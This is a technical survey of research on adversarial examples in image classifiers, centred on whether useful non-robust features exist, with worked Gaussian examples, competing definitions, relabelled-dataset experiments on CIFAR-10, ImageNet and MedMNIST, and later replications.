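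$$\mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\right]=\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]-\varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

Robust usefulness is the correlation minus a penalty proportional to the attacker's budget. The penalty is large when the attacker can move the feature far relative to how much it varies in the data.

Consider d Gaussian coordinates, each with mean 3y/√d and variance 1, independent once the label is fixed. The feature is their sum, so every weight is 1. The sum has mean 3√d·y, and noise of variance d around it. Its total variance across both classes is 9d + d = 10d. The usefulness is therefore

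$$\frac{3\sqrt d}{\sqrt{10d}}=\frac{3}{\sqrt{10}}\approx 0.95$$

The absolute values of the weights add up to d, so the penalty is εd/√(10d), or ε√d/√10. At an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 6/√d, the penalty is 6/√10, about 1.90, and the robust usefulness is about −0.95, which means the attack exactly reverses the correlation. The feature stops being robust at half that budget, 3/√d, which is the size of each coordinate's mean.

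With d = 10,000, this is the sum of the weak coordinates in the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, at the same budget of 0.06. A single weak coordinate has a usefulness of only about 0.03. The strong coordinate has a usefulness of 0.90, which falls to 0.84 under the same attack, but a standard loss slightly favors the sum.

Goh also used the formula to look for non-robust features in photographs of trucks and frogs from CIFAR-10. His features were the directions in which the images vary, from the most variable to the least. Under an ℓ2 attack, the penalty is largest for the directions with the least variation, which correspond to fine, high-frequency patterns. But these directions were also the least useful, and no single direction was both clearly useful and fragile.

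Goh got a useful, non-robust feature only by building one. He took all the directions whose robustness fell below a threshold, gave each the sign that made it agree with the label, and added them up, much as in the Gaussian example. He considers this construction the closest in spirit to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind.

### When the attacker and the data measure distance differently

The penalty in Goh's formula compares two ways of measuring size, the attacker's norm and the spread of the data. Ilyas and colleagues built a small theory on this comparison. In their model, the inputs in each class follow a Gaussian distribution, with mean μ∗ for label +1, mean −μ∗ for label −1, and the same covariance Σ∗. The learner estimates the mean μ and covariance Σ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed data most probable. It then classifies an input x by the sign of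 xᵀΣ⁻¹μ.

The covariance defines a natural distance for the data, called the Mahalanobis distance. If the coordinates are independent, it measures the difference in each coordinate in standard deviations. For example, if two independent coordinates have variances 1 and 0.01, their standard deviations are 1 and 0.1, so a step of 0.1 in the second has the same Mahalanobis length as a step of 1 in the first. But the step in the second coordinate uses only a tenth as much of an attacker's ℓ2 budget.

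The first theorem says that vulnerability comes from this mismatch. It considers an attacker who has no fixed budget but pays a price, set by a constant C, for larger changes. If the coordinates have variances v₁, …, v_d, the extra loss that the attacker causes is, up to a constant factor,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{d}\left[\left(\frac{C v_i}{C v_i-1}\right)^2-1\right]$$

For a fixed total variance, the sum is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the data's distance is then a rescaled ℓ2 distance. With C = 200 and variances of 1 and 0.01, the sum is 3.01, and nearly all of it comes from the low-variance coordinate. If both variances are 0.505, which gives the same total variance, the sum is 0.04.

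The second theorem describes what a learner estimates when it trains against ℓ2 attacks. The estimated mean is still the true mean, but for small enough budgets the covariance becomes

$$\Sigma_r=\tfrac12\Sigma_*+\tfrac1\lambda I+\sqrt{\tfrac1\lambda\Sigma_*+\tfrac14\Sigma_*^2}$$

Here I is the identity matrix, and 1/λ rises from zero as the budget grows. At zero the formula gives back the true covariance. Now let 1/λ be 0.1. The variances of 1 and 0.01 become

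$$0.5+0.1+\sqrt{0.1+0.25}\approx 1.192$$

$$0.005+0.1+\sqrt{0.001+0.000025}\approx 0.137$$

The ratio between them falls from 100 to about 8.7. Robust training treats the low-variance coordinate as much noisier than it is.

Suppose the class means are ±1 in the first coordinate and ±0.1 in the second, and the two coordinates are equally informative. The standard learner gives them weights of 1 and 10, while the robust learner gives them about 0.84 and 0.73. This increases the boundary's distance from each class mean from 0.20 to 0.82. Against ℓ2 changes of up to 0.2, the adversarial risk falls from about 50% to 21%, but the error rate on unchanged inputs rises from 7.9% to 13.9%.

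According to the third theorem, robust training also makes the classifier's gradient easier to interpret. The gradient shows which change to the input raises the score fastest, and ideally it points from one class towards the other. Depending on the class means, the angle between the gradient and that direction in the example can be as large as about 79 degrees with the true covariance, but only about 53 degrees with the robust covariance. This may be why gradients of adversarially trained image networks look more like recognisable objects.

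Ilyas and colleagues conclude that robust training imposes a human preference about which features to use. The proof of their second theorem relaxes the problem slightly by limiting the attacker's changes on average instead of individually. The difference between the relaxed and original problems vanishes as the number of coordinates grows.

A more serious limitation is that the formula for the extra loss doesn't involve the class means. A low-variance coordinate adds just as much to the loss even if both classes have the same mean in it, which makes it useless for telling them apart. The theorem therefore measures how sensitive the fitted model is to a coordinate, whether or not that coordinate is a useful feature.

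### Is the definition too broad?

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, calls the definition of non-robust features "vacuous" because it allows any function to be a feature. Every robust feature then has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on all the data.

Such a twin is easy to build in the two-coordinate data, where only two inputs can occur. Let g(x) equal x₁ at those two inputs and −x₁ everywhere else. Since g matches x₁ on the data, its usefulness is 1. But even the slightest change to x₂ produces an input outside the data and reverses the sign of g, so its robust usefulness is about −1.

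The trick also works for data that fill the whole space, such as Gaussian data. We can reverse a robust feature at every point whose coordinates are all rational numbers. These points have probability zero, so the reversal never affects the data, but every input has such a point arbitrarily close to it.

So any data with a robust feature also have a non-robust one, and we learn nothing about photographs in particular from its existence. Nakkiran wanted an intrinsic definition, which would depend only on the geometry of the data and not on the family of classifiers or the training sample, but he knew of no satisfactory one.

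Engstrom and colleagues did not answer this point directly, but they came closest in remarking that there may be useful non-robust functions of the data that a given model never learns, and that some may be learnable only by certain architectures. This changes the question from which functions exist to which ones training finds. No one expects gradient descent to find a function that depends on whether pixel values are rational. We can keep the hypothesis if we restrict it to features that networks learn, but a non-robust feature is then no longer a property of the data alone.

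Restricting the functions doesn't remove a second problem, which Goh found. Mixing a robust, useful feature with a fragile, useless one can produce a feature that meets the definition. Suppose x₁ = y as before, but x₂ is now +0.005 or −0.005 at random, whatever the label. Consider

$$f(x)=0.8\,x_1+120\,x_2$$

On the data, f equals 0.8y plus or minus 0.6, so its sign is always right. Its variance is 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, and its usefulness is 0.8. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02, the penalty is 0.02 × 120.8, or about 2.4, and the robust usefulness is about −1.6. The attacker can flip the sign of f on every input. By the definition, f is a useful non-robust feature, even though it gets all its information about the label from the robust coordinate and is fragile only because of the noise. A network that had learned f would have the kind of bug that the hypothesis was meant to rule out.

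Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition includes this case but argue that their experiments rule it out. In one, described in the next section, they attacked each image towards a wrong class determined by its true class, then trained a new network on the attacked images with the wrong classes as labels. If the attacked network relied on a mixture like f, the attack would mostly change x₂, while x₁ would still match the original class. In the new training set, x₁ would therefore always be paired with the wrong label. A new network that learned x₁ would misclassify unmodified images, and one that learned only x₂ would do no better than chance. The networks they trained did much better than chance. The same argument applies to the artificial twin, since an attack on g also leaves x₁ almost unchanged.

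This is a good reply about the experiment, but the concept still lacks a definition that matches it. Ilyas and colleagues say their results support a finer statement than their definitions can express. Goh says that finding a definition that separates the two cases is an open problem.

### Definitions that restrict the features

Most later work narrows the set of functions that count as features. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) considers only single coordinates, with mean yμᵢ. It calls a coordinate non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ ε, since the attacker can then push its mean to zero or beyond. This agrees with Goh's formula, because the robust usefulness of a single coordinate is (|μᵢ| − ε) divided by its standard deviation. The definition is intrinsic in Nakkiran's sense and excludes his twins. But it also counts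 useless coordinates with mean zero as non-robust, and it would suit photographs poorly, because single pixels carry little information.

Even these simple features can make adversarial training unstable. Balcan and colleagues study a linear classifier trained to the optimum on each round of attacked data before the next attack. Suppose a coordinate has mean 0.03y, the attack budget is 0.06, and the current weight is positive. The attack shifts the mean to −0.03y, so the next classifier can't give the coordinate a positive weight. If the new weight is negative, the next attack shifts the mean to 0.09y, and the weight becomes positive again. With many such coordinates, the weights may never settle. If the learner instead minimises the worst-case loss directly, it gives the non-robust coordinates zero weight.

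Li and Li build the distinction between robust and non-robust features into their data. Each class in their artificial images has only two fixed vectors, one robust and one non-robust, which rules out twins and mixtures by definition. Because they assume that non-robust features exist, their model can't test whether photographs have them.

Another approach takes the features from a trained network. Ilyas and colleagues did this in their experiments, treating each entry of the network's representation as a feature. *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) does the same for networks that learn what one class looks like, and finds that the non-robust entries don't always help with this task.

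*Robust Feature Inference* (Singh, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2023) also allows weighted sums of the entries. It proves a lower bound on robust usefulness with the same form as Goh's formula, a correlation minus a penalty proportional to the budget. The penalty also grows with how fast the representation can change as the input changes. But the penalty is the same for all the features the paper compares, so the bound ranks them by usefulness alone and would not show that a useful feature is unusually fragile.

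They also tested the ranking on a CIFAR-10 network with standard training, keeping only the highest-ranked features for each class. This lowered standard accuracy from 95.3% to 88.5% and raised accuracy under a PGD attack at 8/255 from 1.0% to only 4.4%, so the features they kept are evidently still fragile.

### Features from the neural tangent kernel

Tsilivis and Kempe (2022), in *What Can the Neural Tangent Kernel Tell Us About Adversarial Robustness?*, derive a list of features from the mathematics of very wide networks. When such a network trains with very small steps, its output on a new input depends on how similar that input is to each training input. The measure of similarity is the neural tangent kernel,

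$$\Theta(x,x')=\nabla_\theta f(x)^\top\,\nabla_\theta f(x')$$

Two inputs are similar if the same small adjustments to the parameters θ would change the network's output on both. In the limit of infinite width, the kernel stays fixed during training and depends only on the architecture.

Now compute the kernel for every pair of training inputs and arrange the values in a table. The table has one eigenvector vᵢ for each training input, with an eigenvalue λᵢ. Each eigenvector is a pattern across the training set, and a large eigenvalue marks a pattern that the kernel represents strongly. The output of the fully trained network is the sum of one term for each pattern:

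$$f^{(i)}(x)=\lambda_i^{-1}\,\Theta(x,X)^\top v_i\, v_i^\top Y$$

X stands for the training inputs and Y for their labels. The product vᵢᵀY measures how well the pattern matches the labels, and Θ(x,X)ᵀvᵢ measures how strongly the new input x shows the pattern. Tsilivis and Kempe call each f⁽ⁱ⁾ a feature. 10,000 CIFAR-10 images of cars and planes give 10,000 features, which add up exactly to the network's output.

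They also replaced correlation with accuracy. A feature's usefulness is the share of inputs on which its sign matches the label, and its robustness is the share on which the sign still matches under attack. A feature is useful if it beats guessing, and non-robust if an attack reduces its accuracy to about zero. This version extends easily to many classes, but it is lenient, since a feature that keeps 20% accuracy under attack counts as robust. It also doesn't exclude Goh's mixtures, because the mixed feature f has an accuracy of 100% on the data and 0% under attack.

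Many of the kernel features were useful but non-robust, and these looked like random noise to people. The robust features mostly had the largest eigenvalues, and some were recognisable. One seemed to represent the image's dominant colour, and another detected horizontal edges. Gradient descent fits the patterns with large eigenvalues first, so a network learns mostly robust features early in training and adds non-robust ones later. Singh and colleagues have since proved a version of this link between eigenvalues and robustness.

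This is better evidence for the hypothesis than the existence of an arbitrary function, because the network's output is the sum of these features. The kernel depends on the architecture, so the features do too, although the leading ones looked similar across seven kernels. Tsilivis and Kempe measured robustness with a single gradient step, so stronger attacks might have moved some features out of the robust group.

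When Tsilivis and Kempe kept only the robust features, they could not get good accuracy without losing robustness. Features that are each robust to attack can evidently combine into a classifier that isn't, which these definitions allow because they use averages. The theory also describes practical networks less closely, because their kernel changes during training, especially adversarial training.

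### Definitions that use other networks or tasks

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, keep the 2019 definitions but count only "data features", which correlate with the data distribution. This restriction alone doesn't address Nakkiran's objection, since a twin that agrees with a robust feature on the data correlates with the label just as well. Their practical test does more to address it. They train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points, average the copies' outputs, and measure how much the attack changes this average relative to how much it usually differs between real images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the average changes about as much as if the image had really changed class, which suggests that the attack altered a data feature. A value near 0 suggests an adversarial bug, a quirk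 of the one network under attack.

No network is likely to learn Nakkiran's twins, so they would not pass this test. Goh's mixtures would usually fail it too, if each copy of the network gave the useless coordinate a different random weight. But copies with the same architecture and training method may share a quirk, which would then pass the test and count as a feature. Crawford and colleagues expect bugs and features to lie on a continuum, and warn that the method may fail when results vary a lot between training runs.

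*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) defines a useful feature more strictly, as one that should also help under other ways of learning, such as training without labels. A feature could easily be useful in the 2019 sense but not in this one.

The 2019 definition is still the usual starting point, but papers adapt it in ways that can give "non-robust feature" quite different meanings. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends it to many classes by calling a feature non-robust if an attack makes it correlate with a different class. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) applies the idea to networks that have to reproduce their input. There, a feature is one coordinate of the input, and it is non-robust if an attack moves it well away from its original value. This version doesn't involve class labels, so a feature need not predict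 anything beyond itself.

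## Can a classifier learn from non-robust features alone?

A classifier can learn from non-robust features alone, though it loses some accuracy. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images that all had the wrong label, and it still labeled 43.7% of ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The training images contained changes too small for people to notice, and only these changes systematically linked the images to their labels in a way that also held for correctly labeled images.

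The definitions in the last section are hard to apply directly, because nobody can list every feature of a photograph and measure how robust it is. Ilyas and colleagues instead used trained networks to approximate the two kinds of features. An adversarially trained network should rely mainly on robust features, while a standard network can use both kinds. The researchers used each network to rebuild the training images, then used standard training to fit a new network to each rebuilt set and tested it on unmodified images.

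### Keeping only the robust features

The robustified dataset should preserve the features that an adversarially trained network uses and make all others useless. In the earlier notation, the goal is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\left[y f(x)\right]=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\left[y f(x)\right] & \text{if the network uses } f\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The procedure for CIFAR-10 approximates this goal:

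1. Train a network adversarially. Ilyas and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a common 50-layer design, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
2. For each training image x with label y, pick another training image x₀ at random, whatever its label.
3. Adjust the pixels of x₀ by gradient descent to make the network's representation of it as close as possible to its representation of x. This takes 1,000 steps of ℓ2 length 0.1, with all values kept between 0 and 1.
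4. Add the adjusted image to the new dataset with the label y.

Suppose x is a horse and x₀ is a truck. The procedure changes the truck image until the network represents it much as it represents the horse, then stores the result with the label "horse". Other patterns in the truck photograph may survive, but they won't predict the label, because the procedure might start from a frog for the next horse. If it started from x, no pixel would change, because the representation would already match.

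This assumes, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge, that adjusting the features the network uses does not change any other features. They could not check this assumption because they had no access to the other features.

As a control, they repeated the procedure with a standard network in step 1. The rebuilt images then tended to look like the starting image, so a person would see a truck with the label "horse". They trained new networks on both datasets with standard training, and attacked them on the ordinary test images:

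| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ordinary images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, ordinary images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robustified images | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, control images | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

The networks in the last two rows both had standard training on rebuilt images, and their standard accuracy is similar. Only the one trained on robustified images has any real robustness, so the robustness must come from the network that guided the rebuilding. Stronger attacks, including PGD with up to 2,500 steps, lowered the accuracy of the network trained on robustified images by no more than two points.

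Some researchers had blamed adversarial examples on training choices such as stochastic gradient descent or the ResNet design. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that these choices don't always produce a fragile network, since the same choices produced a partly robust one when the training data was the robustified dataset.

Still, 48.2% is well below the 82.5% that adversarial training achieves. Part of the gap comes from overfitting and part from the rebuilt images looking unlike ordinary ones. At a budget of 0.25, robust accuracy was 77.3% on the rebuilt training images, 62.5% on new images rebuilt the same way, and 48.3% on ordinary test images. Robust accuracy also falls quickly under larger attacks. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, it was 2.0% at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

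Ilyas and colleagues also tried starting from random noise instead of a photograph, which took 10,000 steps per image. The robustified version worked about as well as before, with 84.1% standard accuracy and 29.4% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.5. The control version reached only 45.6% standard accuracy, perhaps because images built from noise are too unlike photographs.

### Attaching labels to non-robust features

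The robustified dataset shows what happens when non-robust features stop predicting the label. The opposite experiment makes them the only features that predict it correctly:

1. Train a standard network on ordinary images.
2. For each training image of class y, choose a target class t. For the random-target dataset, draw t at random from all the classes. For the fixed-target dataset, always use the next class in the list, so that every cat has the target "deer", and every truck, which is last, has the target "airplane".
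3. Use PGD to change the image until the network assigns it to t. For CIFAR-10, this takes 100 steps of length 0.1 within an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.
4. Add the changed image to the new dataset with the label t.

A person who looked through the fixed-target dataset would see ordinary photographs of cats, all labelled "deer".

The two-coordinate data from earlier show what a new classifier can learn from this. The inputs are (1, 0.01) for label +1 and (−1, −0.01) for label −1, and the attacker has an ℓ∞ budget of 0.02. With fixed targets, the attacker changes (1, 0.01) to (0.98, −0.01) and stores it as −1, and changes (−1, −0.01) to (−0.98, 0.01) and stores it as +1. In the new dataset, the fragile coordinate x₂ always has the same sign as the label, and the robust coordinate x₁ always has the opposite sign.

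Both coordinates therefore predict the new labels perfectly. A classifier that learns to use x₂ also gets every original input right, but one that learns to use x₁ gets them all wrong, because it has learned that a positive x₁ means −1. The attack can't prevent this because its budget is too small to change the sign of x₁, the robust feature.

With random targets, half the inputs have their own class as the target. Inputs labeled +1 then have an x₁ of either 1.02 or −0.98, which averages 0.02, so x₁ predicts the label only weakly. Goh (2019) showed in *Robust Feature Leakage* that such weak correlations between robust features and labels explain part of the accuracy on the random-target dataset.

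As with Goh's mixed features in the last section, a new network would do no better than chance on ordinary images if the attacks changed only patterns that don't predict the label.

### The results in 2019

Ilyas and colleagues trained new networks on these datasets and tested them on ordinary images with the correct labels. Besides CIFAR-10, they used Restricted ImageNet, which sorts photographs of animals into nine broad groups, with a larger ℓ2 budget of 3:

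| Training set | CIFAR-10 test accuracy | Restricted ImageNet test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed-target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

All of these scores are far higher than chance mistakes could produce. Later experiments have reproduced the effect, though Crawford and colleagues got only 33.4% with fixed targets. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set that other researchers collected to check for overfitting to the old one, the random-target network scored 55% and the fixed-target network 44%.

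The groups in Restricted ImageNet are very unequal, so its figures need some care. Dogs account for 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes. If every class supplies the same number of test images, a classifier that always predicts "dog" scores 58%, not far below 64.4%. But training on the fixed-target dataset would not bias a network towards that answer. All the dogs in it have some other label, and the images labelled "dog" come from a single other group, so they make up at most about a tenth of the dataset.

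The fixed-target result also shows that when the two kinds of feature conflicted, the new network's predictions matched the non-robust features more often than the robust ones, even though both had predicted the training labels. On an ordinary cat photograph, non-robust features point to "cat", but robust features point to "deer", because every cat in the training set had that label. Ilyas and colleagues found that the network gave the true class for 43.7% of test images, the next class in the list for 16.2%, and one of the other eight classes for the rest.

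Attacking an adversarially trained network to build the fixed-target dataset reversed the outcome. An attack budget of 0.5 rarely changes that network's output, so the attack adds little that predicts the new label. A network trained on the result gave the true class for only 5.8% of test images and the next class for 65.5%, because it had learned to label cats as deer, for example. This control shows that not every small PGD change, followed by relabelling, produces a good classifier.

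With random targets, the same control gave 25.2%, well above chance. Attacks on a robust network evidently leave something useful in the images, and a simple calculation shows how this can happen.

### How small changes can carry so much information

Consider a linear classifier for two classes whose weights are the average of each training image multiplied by its label:

$$w=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} y_n x_n$$

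This is the result of a single gradient step from zero with the simplest loss. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of ε who wants the label t moves every image by ε in the direction of w if t is +1, and in the opposite direction if t is −1. A second learner applies the same averaging rule to the attacked images and their new labels. Since t² is always 1, its weights are

$$w'=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N} t_n x_n+\varepsilon\,\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

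The first term comes from the photographs and the second from the attacks. Because the targets are random, the photographs enter with random signs and largely cancel. A typical CIFAR-10 image has an ℓ2 length of about 30, so with 50,000 images the first term has a length of about 30/√50,000, or 0.13. The attacks all point in the same direction, so with a budget of 0.5 the second term has a length of 0.5. The second classifier therefore has nearly the same weights as the first, even though each attack was tiny compared with the image it changed.

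With fixed targets, every label is reversed, so the first term is exactly −w. The two terms then combine to

$$w'=\left(\varepsilon-\|w\|\right)\frac{w}{\|w\|}$$

The second classifier agrees with the first only if the attack budget is larger than the length of w. If the budget is smaller, the second classifier gives the opposite answer to the first on every input. The length of w is the average distance by which the training images lie on the correct side of the first classifier's boundary, so an attack with a larger budget reverses the average correlation between that classifier's score and the label. A feature is non-robust when an attack can reverse its correlation with the label in this way.

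So in this simple case, a classifier learns a useful feature from a fixed-target dataset only if that feature is non-robust, but it can learn either kind from a random-target dataset. The fixed-target result is therefore better evidence for the hypothesis, even though the classifier's accuracy is lower.

In *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) proved a similar result for neural networks. They studied two classes and a network so wide that each weight barely moves during training. They first showed that, apart from a small remainder, the perturbation for any one image points along a weighted sum of all the training images, each multiplied by its label. Images similar to the perturbed one get more weight. A single perturbation that looks like noise can therefore contain information about the entire training set.

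They then train a second network on the attacked images with random new labels. They prove that it gives the same output as the first on any input where two simplified scores, which approximate the two networks' outputs, have the same sign and are both far enough from zero. More input coordinates make these conditions easier to meet. More training images and a larger budget also help, but only up to a point. The proof requires the number of neurons to grow at least as fast as the square of the number of coordinates, though in simulations with 100 coordinates, about 100 neurons were enough.

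The theorem holds for any data distribution, a big improvement on earlier work by the same researchers, which needed the training images to be nearly at right angles to each other. But it doesn't require the first network to be accurate. It explains how one network can copy another through the attacks, and only the measured test accuracy shows that what it copied is useful. Kumano and colleagues also acknowledge that their network works directly with sums of pixels, whereas deep networks probably use more abstract features. Deep networks do learn well from such data in practice. The researchers' earlier work reports 77% accuracy on CIFAR-10, higher than the original 63.3%.

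### The transfer test

Ilyas and colleagues also tested their explanation of transfer, that separately trained networks pick up similar non-robust features. They compared five network architectures and made two measurements for each:

- They trained the architecture on the fixed-target dataset made by attacking a ResNet-50, and recorded its accuracy on ordinary test images.
- They gave the architecture standard training on ordinary images, and recorded how often adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50 also fooled it.

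Architectures that more readily learned the non-robust features the ResNet-50 uses were also easier to fool with adversarial examples made for the ResNet-50, as the hypothesis predicts.

A transferred attack can succeed by causing any mistake, so Ilyas and colleagues ran a stricter test that Nakkiran had suggested. They counted an attack only if the second network predicted the exact class the attacker had aimed for, and they found the same pattern. Engstrom and colleagues later added a dataset that Nakkiran had made with attacks designed not to transfer. Networks learned almost nothing useful from it, so the result fell close to the same trend line.

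Five architectures are a small sample, and the correlation among them could have another cause. For example, an architecture that resembles the ResNet-50 might both learn more easily from its adversarial examples and share more of its faults. But shared faults alone could not explain the accuracy on ordinary images, because a fault that doesn't help classify those images wouldn't raise accuracy on them. So the test supports the idea that useful features transfer, but it doesn't show how much of all transfer they explain.

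Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2023), in *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, found that two networks fooled by the same adversarial image tend to give it the same wrong label. They also found that even similar networks sometimes give it different wrong labels, however large or small the change to the image. Their explanation is that both networks respond to the non-robust features in the image but use them differently, so a pattern that one network links to "dog" might be linked to "frog" by another.

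### Non-robust features in medical images

CIFAR-10 and ImageNet consist of everyday photographs, and their non-robust features might have come from something specific to such collections. In April 2026, *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* extended the random-target experiment to five medical datasets from the MedMNIST collection: tissue slides (PathMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST).

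The researchers trained three networks of the same design, a WideResNet, for each dataset:

- The base network had standard training on the original images, so it could use every feature.
- The non-robust-only network had standard training on a random-target dataset. To build it, the researchers took the images that the base network classified correctly, attacked each one towards a random class with 100 steps of PGD, and relabelled it with that class.
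- The robust network had adversarial training with a loss called TRADES. This adds the ordinary loss on the unmodified image to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs before and after an attack.

All attacks had an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. The researchers shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels and trained every network from scratch, because a pretrained network would have brought features learned from other images. They also searched over many training settings for each network, so that none would do badly just because of poor settings. Some diseases and tissues are much rarer than others in these data, so the researchers report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies for each class.

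The non-robust-only networks did much better than chance on all five datasets. Their balanced accuracy on unmodified test images was 59.2% for PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% for PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50%. To a specialist, the training images for these networks would have looked like ordinary scans with mostly meaningless diagnoses.

The PneumoniaMNIST figure may be more informative. The dataset has only two classes, so an attack towards a wrong class always targets the other. If the researchers never used an image's own class as its target, their random-target dataset was also a fixed-target dataset, and its robust features pointed to the wrong diagnosis. On the datasets with more classes, faint traces of robust features could account for some of the accuracy, and the study has no fixed-target version to check this.

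The base networks were the most accurate on unmodified images, followed by the robust networks and then the non-robust-only ones. Adversarial training cost between 2 and 12 points. On PathMNIST it lowered balanced accuracy from 88.6% to 76.1%, and on OctMNIST from 82.9% to 72.6%. In return, the robust networks withstood most attacks by AutoAttack, while the other networks got almost every attacked image wrong:

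| Dataset | Robust network, AutoAttack at 4/255 | Robust network, unmodified images | Points lost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| OrganSMNIST | 67.9% | 73.7% | 5.8 |
| PneumoniaMNIST | 73.9% | 83.7% | 9.8 |
| BreastMNIST | 64.8% | 74.8% | 10.0 |
| OctMNIST | 59.0% | 72.6% | 13.6 |
| PathMNIST | 57.5% | 76.1% | 18.6 |

The researchers conclude that non-robust features substantially improve accuracy on ordinary medical images. The networks trained only on non-robust features show that these features predict the label, but the drop in accuracy from adversarial training is weaker evidence of how much they add. Raghunathan and colleagues showed that adversarial training can also lower accuracy because robust functions take more examples to learn, and some of these medical datasets are small.

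The study also tested the networks on corrupted images, because a hospital is more likely to encounter a blurred scan than an adversarial attack. MedMNIST-C contains the same test images after changes such as blurring, added noise, altered contrast and JPEG compression. These changes aren't designed to fool a particular network, and a feature that an attacker can flip might well survive them.

In most cases, the non-robust features were little help on corrupted images. Averaged over the corruptions, the base network's balanced accuracy on OctMNIST fell from 82.9% to 27.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four classes, while the robust network still scored 60.9%. On PathMNIST, the base network fell to 24.9% and the robust network to 45.8%. The non-robust-only networks generally dropped to just above chance. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where the robust network was not the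 best and the non-robust-only network still did well.

The choice of network therefore depends on where it will be used. The base network makes fewer mistakes when new scans come from the same machines and settings as the training data, but the robust network is usually safer when image quality varies. The robust network's output may also be easier to check. For a CT slice of a kidney, the pixels that most affected its output lay mainly on relevant anatomy and stayed much the same after an attack, while those for the base network looked like noise and changed markedly. The researchers suggest asking doctors which kind of network they would prefer.

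Doubling the budget to 8/255 didn't change the overall pattern. The robust networks became slightly less accurate on unmodified images. The non-robust-only networks improved on some datasets and got worse on others, but stayed well above chance.

One weakness of the corruption results, which the researchers point out, is that they did not train any network on blurred or noisy images. This common and easy precaution might have closed much of the gap between the base and robust networks. The corruptions are also artificial, and scans from a different hospital could differ in other ways. All the networks share one convolutional design and classify small two-dimensional images. At 32 by 32 pixels, these images lack much of the fine detail that a radiologist would use, so both the robust and the non-robust features of a full-size scan could be quite different.

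## Do the dataset experiments prove that the features are real?

In January 2026, Crawford and colleagues reported a replication of the dataset experiments on CIFAR-10. A network trained on the random-target dataset, where each attacked image is labelled with the randomly chosen class it was attacked towards, classified 62.0% of ordinary test images correctly. A network trained on the fixed-target dataset, where all images from one class get the same new label (every cat is labelled "deer", for example), classified 33.4% correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

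The effect is well established, but its size varies. The original figures were 63.3% and 43.7%, but *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021) reported only 46.8% and 21.9% with the same 50-layer design. The fixed-target result evidently depends a lot on the details of the attack and the training.

Ilyas and colleagues inferred from their results that photographs contain useful patterns that a small attack can flip. Critics mostly accept the results but question this inference. The attacks might add faint traces of ordinary robust features, or the second network might just copy the first. Or the patterns might be useful only to networks that learn from labels.

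### Can a small attack add robust features?

As in the two-coordinate example, an attack towards random labels can leave a weak correlation between a robust feature and the new labels. Engstrom and colleagues describe a case with a single feature, f, which is 1 for every cat and −1 for every dog. An attack that can move f by 0.1 raises f's correlation with the random labels from 0 to about 0.1.

This small correlation is easy to learn because, with 50,000 images, chance typically produces a correlation of only about 0.004. A linear classifier will therefore give f a positive weight, and any positive weight is enough to classify every unmodified image correctly, even without non-robust features. Fixed targets prevent this, because f then predicts the wrong class.

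Goh measured how much this leakage matters on CIFAR-10. To get features that were certain to be robust, he took the ten weighted sums of pixels, one for each class, from a robust linear classifier. Because the worst possible change to a linear feature can be calculated exactly, he could verify that at least 80% of the classifier's outputs on test images stay the same under any ℓ2 change of up to 0.25. He then trained a new linear classifier on the attacked images, using only these ten numbers for each image. Its accuracy on ordinary test images was 23.5% with random targets and 6.8% with fixed targets.

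Goh compares these figures with totals of 88% and 44%. The 44% matches the fixed-target result for CIFAR-10, but the 88% appears to be a mistake. Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for random targets on CIFAR-10, and their 87.9% is for Restricted ImageNet. Leakage therefore explains a larger share of the random-target result than Goh's comparison suggests. The random-target network scored 53.3 points above chance, and Goh's ten features alone scored 13.5 points above it, about a quarter as much. He calls this a weak lower bound on leakage because nonlinear robust features could leak more.

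The fixed-target accuracy of 6.8% is below the 10% expected from guessing, so the robust features did point to the wrong classes, as intended. This result also counters a possible objection to Goh's test, that the attacks might have flipped some of his features because they had a budget of 0.5 and he checked robustness only up to 0.25. If the attacks had flipped most of the features, those features would have helped on ordinary images, and the accuracy would have been above 10%.

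Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target accuracy, but that the random-target result should be interpreted cautiously. Engstrom and colleagues agree that leakage is possible and say this possibility was one of their main reasons for making the fixed-target dataset.

### Are robust and non-robust features separate?

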